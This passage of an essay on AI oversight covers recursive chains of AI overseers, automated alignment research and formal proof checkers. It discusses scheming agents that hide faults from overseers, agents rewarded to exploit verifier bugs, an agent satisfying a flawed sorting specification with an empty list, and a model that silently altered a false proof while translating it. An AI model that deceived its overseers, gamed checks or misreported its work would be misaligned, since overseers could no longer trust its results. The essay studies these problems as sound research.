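Someone outside the chain has to repair a wrong acceptance. The engineer could keep model B available, test it again when better tests exist, and repeat every later acceptance if B fails. She has to spend trusted time on each link she revisits, so her work grows with the number of links rather than the number of outputs that the accepted models produce or judge. Longer chains also need more reliable links. For ten links to have a 99% chance of all succeeding, each needs about a 99.9% chance.

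### Does the first assistant already have to be safe?

The post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that the argument for recursive oversight is circular. Developers claim that a new system is safe because a safe assistant helped them check it, but they have not yet shown how to build that assistant. The post compares this to a proof by induction that lacks a base case. It favors aligning AI on simpler tasks that people can judge competently without AI help, and avoiding building anything as ambitious as an AI chief executive.

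Iterated amplification partly removes the circularity of relying on trained models to oversee training. It starts with a person working alone, because the first model knows nothing and can't help. Early training therefore uses only answers that the person can produce herself, so these labels don't depend on a trusted model. But a model could learn to give correct answers in training and still behave badly elsewhere, so the claim that training on these labels produces a safe assistant remains circular.

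One commenter on the post argued that restricting AI to simple tasks would not prevent the danger, because larger models become able to do complicated and harmful things whether or not anyone trains them for complicated work. The commenter thought it would be better to stop building such capable models, but that if they exist anyway, people will probably need help from aligned AI systems. The post's author answered that the two restrictions could be combined, and that the training method also affects whether a model pursues goals. This exchange concerns whether people should attempt recursive oversight, and even if the commenter is right that they will need capable assistants, that doesn't supply the missing base case.

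The assistant does not have to be fully safe if people can check its help. An untrusted model that points to a particular line of code gives the engineer something to test, as critics did in the successful debate experiments. The objection is stronger when she cannot test the assistant's opinion and has to accept it. This is normal in nested oversight, where each accepted model makes the final judgment on the next.

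The post also proposes a safeguard that doesn't require full trust in the assistant. People would judge a system once without AI help and once with it, and the developer would release it only if both judgements were favourable. If unaided reviewers miss 40% of dangerous systems and assisted reviewers miss 10%, only 4% of dangerous systems would pass both reviews, provided the misses are independent. A deceptive assistant could not get a system approved on its own. The safeguard gets weaker as systems become harder for unaided people to understand, which is when developers most need help.

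Leike's standard, that each new system should be more aligned than the current ones, requires less of each step but still depends on a reliable comparison. If model B hides its faults from model A, B may appear to be an improvement and become the judge of the next comparison.

### Judgements that remain after the task is divided

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that their successors are safe. Agent 0 gathers evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 gathers evidence about Agent 2, and people gradually delegate more of the work. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden objective. The paper argues that even if Agent 0 meets this requirement, the chain could still fail through unintentional mistakes.

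The paper focuses on what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which humans systematically misjudge. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably recognise buses even if they can't define one precisely. Deciding what a laboratory test implies about an agent's real-world behaviour is much harder to supervise, and dividing the task can leave parts that need the same kind of judgement.

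Training on human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because it removes only those that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. The paper gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. In other fields, researchers often correct poor judgements when a later experiment fails. Safety researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover their mistake only after a dangerous agent has been released.

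Recombining the parts is a separate difficulty. In a debate about a mathematical claim, the parts combine logically, so the judge knows what follows if each part is true. In an assessment of an agent's safety, each part provides a probability, and the same hidden mistake may affect many of these probabilities.

Like a pool of similar checkers, studies that rest on the same theory can provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Suppose ten studies find no sign that Agent 1 is scheming. Each would certainly reach this result if the agent were honest, and would reach it by mistake a third of the time if the agent were scheming. Someone who starts with even odds and treats the studies as independent would put the chance of scheming at about one in 59,000. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is wrong and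 every study would look reassuring regardless, the chance of scheming is about one in 21. Further studies based on the same theory would barely lower it.

Every study in this example could be carried out perfectly, and a person could check each one without finding a mistake, because the error is in how the studies are combined. A chain of overseers would pass the error on, since people would accept Agent 1 based on the assessment and then rely on its research about Agent 2.

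The developer could ask an agent to pick a few important studies, which would make the connections between them easier to understand, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. The paper suggests that agents could instead write a small set of new studies that capture the findings of the whole body of research. Developers would score this set by how well a separate agent, reading only the new studies, predicts the original conclusions. Reviewers would have less to read, but a set that reproduces the original conclusions would also reproduce any error they share.

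The paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how common such errors are or how strongly they are connected. Researchers could test how well task division works by splitting completed projects among people who don't know the results, then comparing their combined conclusion with the original researchers' findings.

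## Proof checkers as a small trusted core

Mistakes can pass up a chain of overseers when nobody can fully test each judgement, but a small program can check every step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it. If the engineer can state exactly what her company's code must do, AI agents can search for a proof that the code does it, and she needn't care how they found it. She still has to check that they proved what she meant.

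### How a small kernel checks a large proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples. People, search programs and language models can all write the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program at its centre, confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a deliberately minimal kernel of a few hundred lines of code, while other kernels run to thousands.

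Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny proof that shows what such checking involves. Suppose that an attack on the company's server works only if two settings, $x$ and $y$, meet four conditions at once:

1. $x$ is on or $y$ is on.
2. $x$ is on or $y$ is off.
3. $x$ is off or $y$ is on.
4. $x$ is off or $y$ is off.

A search program claims that no combination meets all four, so the attack is impossible. Its proof adds two steps:

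5. $x$ is on (from 1 and 2). If $x$ were off, condition 1 would require $y$ to be on, which breaks condition 2.
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4). Since $x$ is on, condition 3 requires $y$ to be on, which breaks condition 4.

Each step names the lines it relies on, so the checker never has to search. In this example, the checker could instead have tried all four combinations. A hundred settings would have more than $10^{30}$ combinations, but the proof might still be short. Some proofs are long (the largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes), but a computer can still check them.

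### Many provers and parallel checking

If the kernel has no bugs, a dishonest prover can waste checking time but cannot get a false statement accepted. This removes the limit that fallible tests put on success from repeated attempts, which was 16% for a coding agent that solved a task on 2% of attempts. With a checker that accepts all valid proofs and no others, an agent that finds a proof on 2% of independent attempts succeeds 87% of the time within 100 attempts and 99.8% of the time within 300. Provers with shared errors may all fail to find a proof, but their agreement cannot get an invalid one accepted.

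Several processors can also share the checking. One can check step 6 assuming that step 5 holds, while another checks step 5, and the proof is valid if every step passes. A chain of overseers cannot work this way, because each overseer must be accepted before it can start work. In Philipp's rough timings on a laptop, one checker took about 38% as long with eight threads as with one. By Amdahl's formula, that 2.6-fold speedup corresponds to 29% of the work being serial. The trusted work still grows with the length of the proof, but a computer does all of it.

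### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the engineer wants a function $f$ that sorts any list $L$ of customer names. She writes the requirement as

$$\forall L:\ \mathrm{Sorted}(f(L)),$$

which means that the output is always in alphabetical order. An AI agent writes a function that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no names out of order, so the statement is true and the kernel accepts the proof. She forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input:

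$$\forall L:\ \mathrm{Sorted}(f(L))\ \wedge\ f(L)\text{ is a rearrangement of }L.$$

A better kernel would not have helped, because the proof contained no mistake.

Software that translates a problem into logic can cause the same failure. Philipp gave Sundance, a program that proves logical statements, a script that assumes $x=1$, withdraws that assumption and then assumes $x=2$. The final problem contains no contradiction. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that $x$ cannot be both 1 and 2, and Philipp's checker accepted the proof. To catch this, a checker has to read the original script itself and compare it with the proof's assumptions.

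Specialists make such mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems by hand, then had AI models audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions and missing assumptions, mostly trivial, in seven of the original papers. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

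The audits show that AI can help even when nobody trusts its verdict, since the researchers could check each mismatch it reported. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a useful division of labour between two AI reviewers. One compares a formal statement with its source clause by clause, while the other tries to prove or refute the statement through an easy loophole, such as the empty list. After repairs, 139 of 200 statements passed both reviews and the other 61 had only minor problems, though these are the AI reviewers' own verdicts.

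AI verdicts are less reliable when nobody checks them. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether formal statements from 18 Lean projects matched their informal sources. The best model was right in 82.7% of 197 cases, whereas calling every statement a mismatch would have scored 56%. Another AI model wrote the initial reference answers, and a person decided the cases it marked as uncertain, so the score partly measures agreement between models.

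A reviewer may also have to follow definitions through many files to understand a single statement. Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem about Brownian motion that is linked to 227 definitions and other items. A selection tool reduced these to 14 that a person needed to review.

### AI-built checkers for untrusted solvers

Companies that verify software often rely on programs much larger than a proof kernel. To check whether a program meets its specification, Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, generates many logical queries and sends them to a solver called z3. Verus accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no counterexample exists. Researchers have found dozens of bugs in z3 that could make these results wrong, and an AI agent rewarded for passing verification has an incentive to exploit them.

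Philipp had AI agents modify z3 to write a proof with each of these answers, and build checkers for the proofs. For most types of proof, the agents built two checkers, and a false proof would have to pass both to be accepted. For the first, they wrote the checking rules in Isabelle, proved that a checker following them accepts no false claim, and used Isabelle to generate a program from the rules. Separate agents then wrote the second, faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the rules.

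Verus had relied on z3 to verify the Rust checkers, so the agents also had the checkers examine every z3 answer Verus had used. The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 programs. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and the other 16 went through a separate system with only one checker. The 20 programs were the Rust checkers and Philipp's own examples, so the results do not show how much of other people's code the method can cover.

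The agents' own tests passed even though serious faults remained. Philipp had the rules for one translation step reviewed six times, and four of the reviews found faults. In one of those four, the reviewer built an input that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false query. In another test, swapping the commands that end the program made a checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected. Verus still accepted the altered checker because the verification at that point did not cover the code that prints the verdict.

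A person reviewed the specifications but read none of the code or proofs that the agents wrote, including the parsers, which convert input files into the form that the checkers use. If a parser misreads the input, a valid proof may be about the wrong problem, as with Sundance. The parser for one type of query had no second version to compare it with. A review found no error in it, but the agents' tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately introduced faults. Three of those could have led the system to certify false claims, for instance by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which caught all 18.

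| Code | Lines | Did a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle theories and Rust checkers | about 132,000 | Only the specifications |
| Specifications and their copies in Verus | about 5,100 | Yes |
| Trusted parsers, drivers and input/output code | up to 8,500 | No |

The trusted core also includes the Isabelle kernel, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust programs, so it is much larger than a proof kernel. People read less than half of the new trusted code.

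Philipp also planted defects to see which safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the surrounding tools had six gaps. For example, one tool stopped agents from changing an approved specification in an editor but not with an ordinary system command. Philipp closed the gaps and repeated the same attacks, but this test doesn't show how the system would handle new ones. Nearly all the agents were copies of one AI model, so their reviews may have shared errors.

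A small proof checker can still be unreliable. Philipp found faults in three existing checkers, one of which read −010 as −8 and so accepted a false proof. Verus has three known bugs that let it accept false claims, which is a good reason to require a second, independent checker.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had supplied a Lean proof for every result. In the October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of only "many of the proofs", with more to follow. About 42%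 of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and said it would correct any errors in new versions while keeping the old versions public. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results appeared without full verification.

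Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, but according to Infobae's later report, outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but the error rate could be higher because outside experts have not checked most of the rest.

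Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

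Reprocessing Lean proofs takes much less human effort. For *Studying proof data with proof theory*, dated two weeks after the release, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects. Aryal studied the structure of the proofs but did not examine whether the formal statements matched the manuscripts. At least one formal statement differs from its manuscript. Qiu and colleagues point out that the manuscript HyperbolicObstruction requires a two-dimensional object, but its Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI's own notes on the formal version acknowledge the omission.

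Even when the statements match, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the true claim that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge0\quad\text{for } x\ge-1.$$

In one test, an AI model was asked to translate a false proof into Lean. The proof factored an expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x=0$, where the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the translation because the theorem was true and the corrected proof was valid, even though the written proof was wrong.

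Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, but this worst-case result does not show how often translation fails in practice.

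AI models can also check written proofs directly, without a kernel. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for reviewing proofs, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven may not all belong to the October collection. For a different AI-assisted manuscript, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with a revised proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. An AI review that finds no errors is therefore much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than acceptance by a kernel.

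### Beyond mathematics and specified software

Mathematics is a favourable case for translation because its terms usually have exact definitions. Specialists still made mistakes in 11 of 50 statements, so requirements written in everyday language are probably at least as hard to translate, though these figures do not measure that directly. Technical standards can be faulty too. Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in the definition of one operation in the standard language for solver queries. A literal reading of another definition disagreed with z3 on 12,867 inputs.

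For the code change, the engineer could formalise the rule that no user may read another customer's records, once she has defined users, records and reading. She could not easily formalise a requirement that a new page be simple to use. A specification can also be correct but leave out something important. Philipp's specification for one checker requires only that it never accept a false claim. A program could meet that requirement and still secretly send its input to an outsider, or reject valid proofs after receiving a hidden signal.

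Where a precise specification is possible, the amount the engineer has to read need not grow with the length of the code. Liang noted that formal proofs could keep the work of checking constant. The rules for Philipp's simplest proof format take 26 lines of Isabelle, while the fast checker for it has almost 7,700 lines of Rust. But a company that keeps adding features also keeps adding requirements, and someone has to decide whether each new one matches what the company intends.

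Nobody has formalised questions such as whether an AI system is scheming in a way that a kernel could check. Interactive proofs that treat human judgement as an oracle can verify a calculation based on people's answers, but the result is only as good as those answers.
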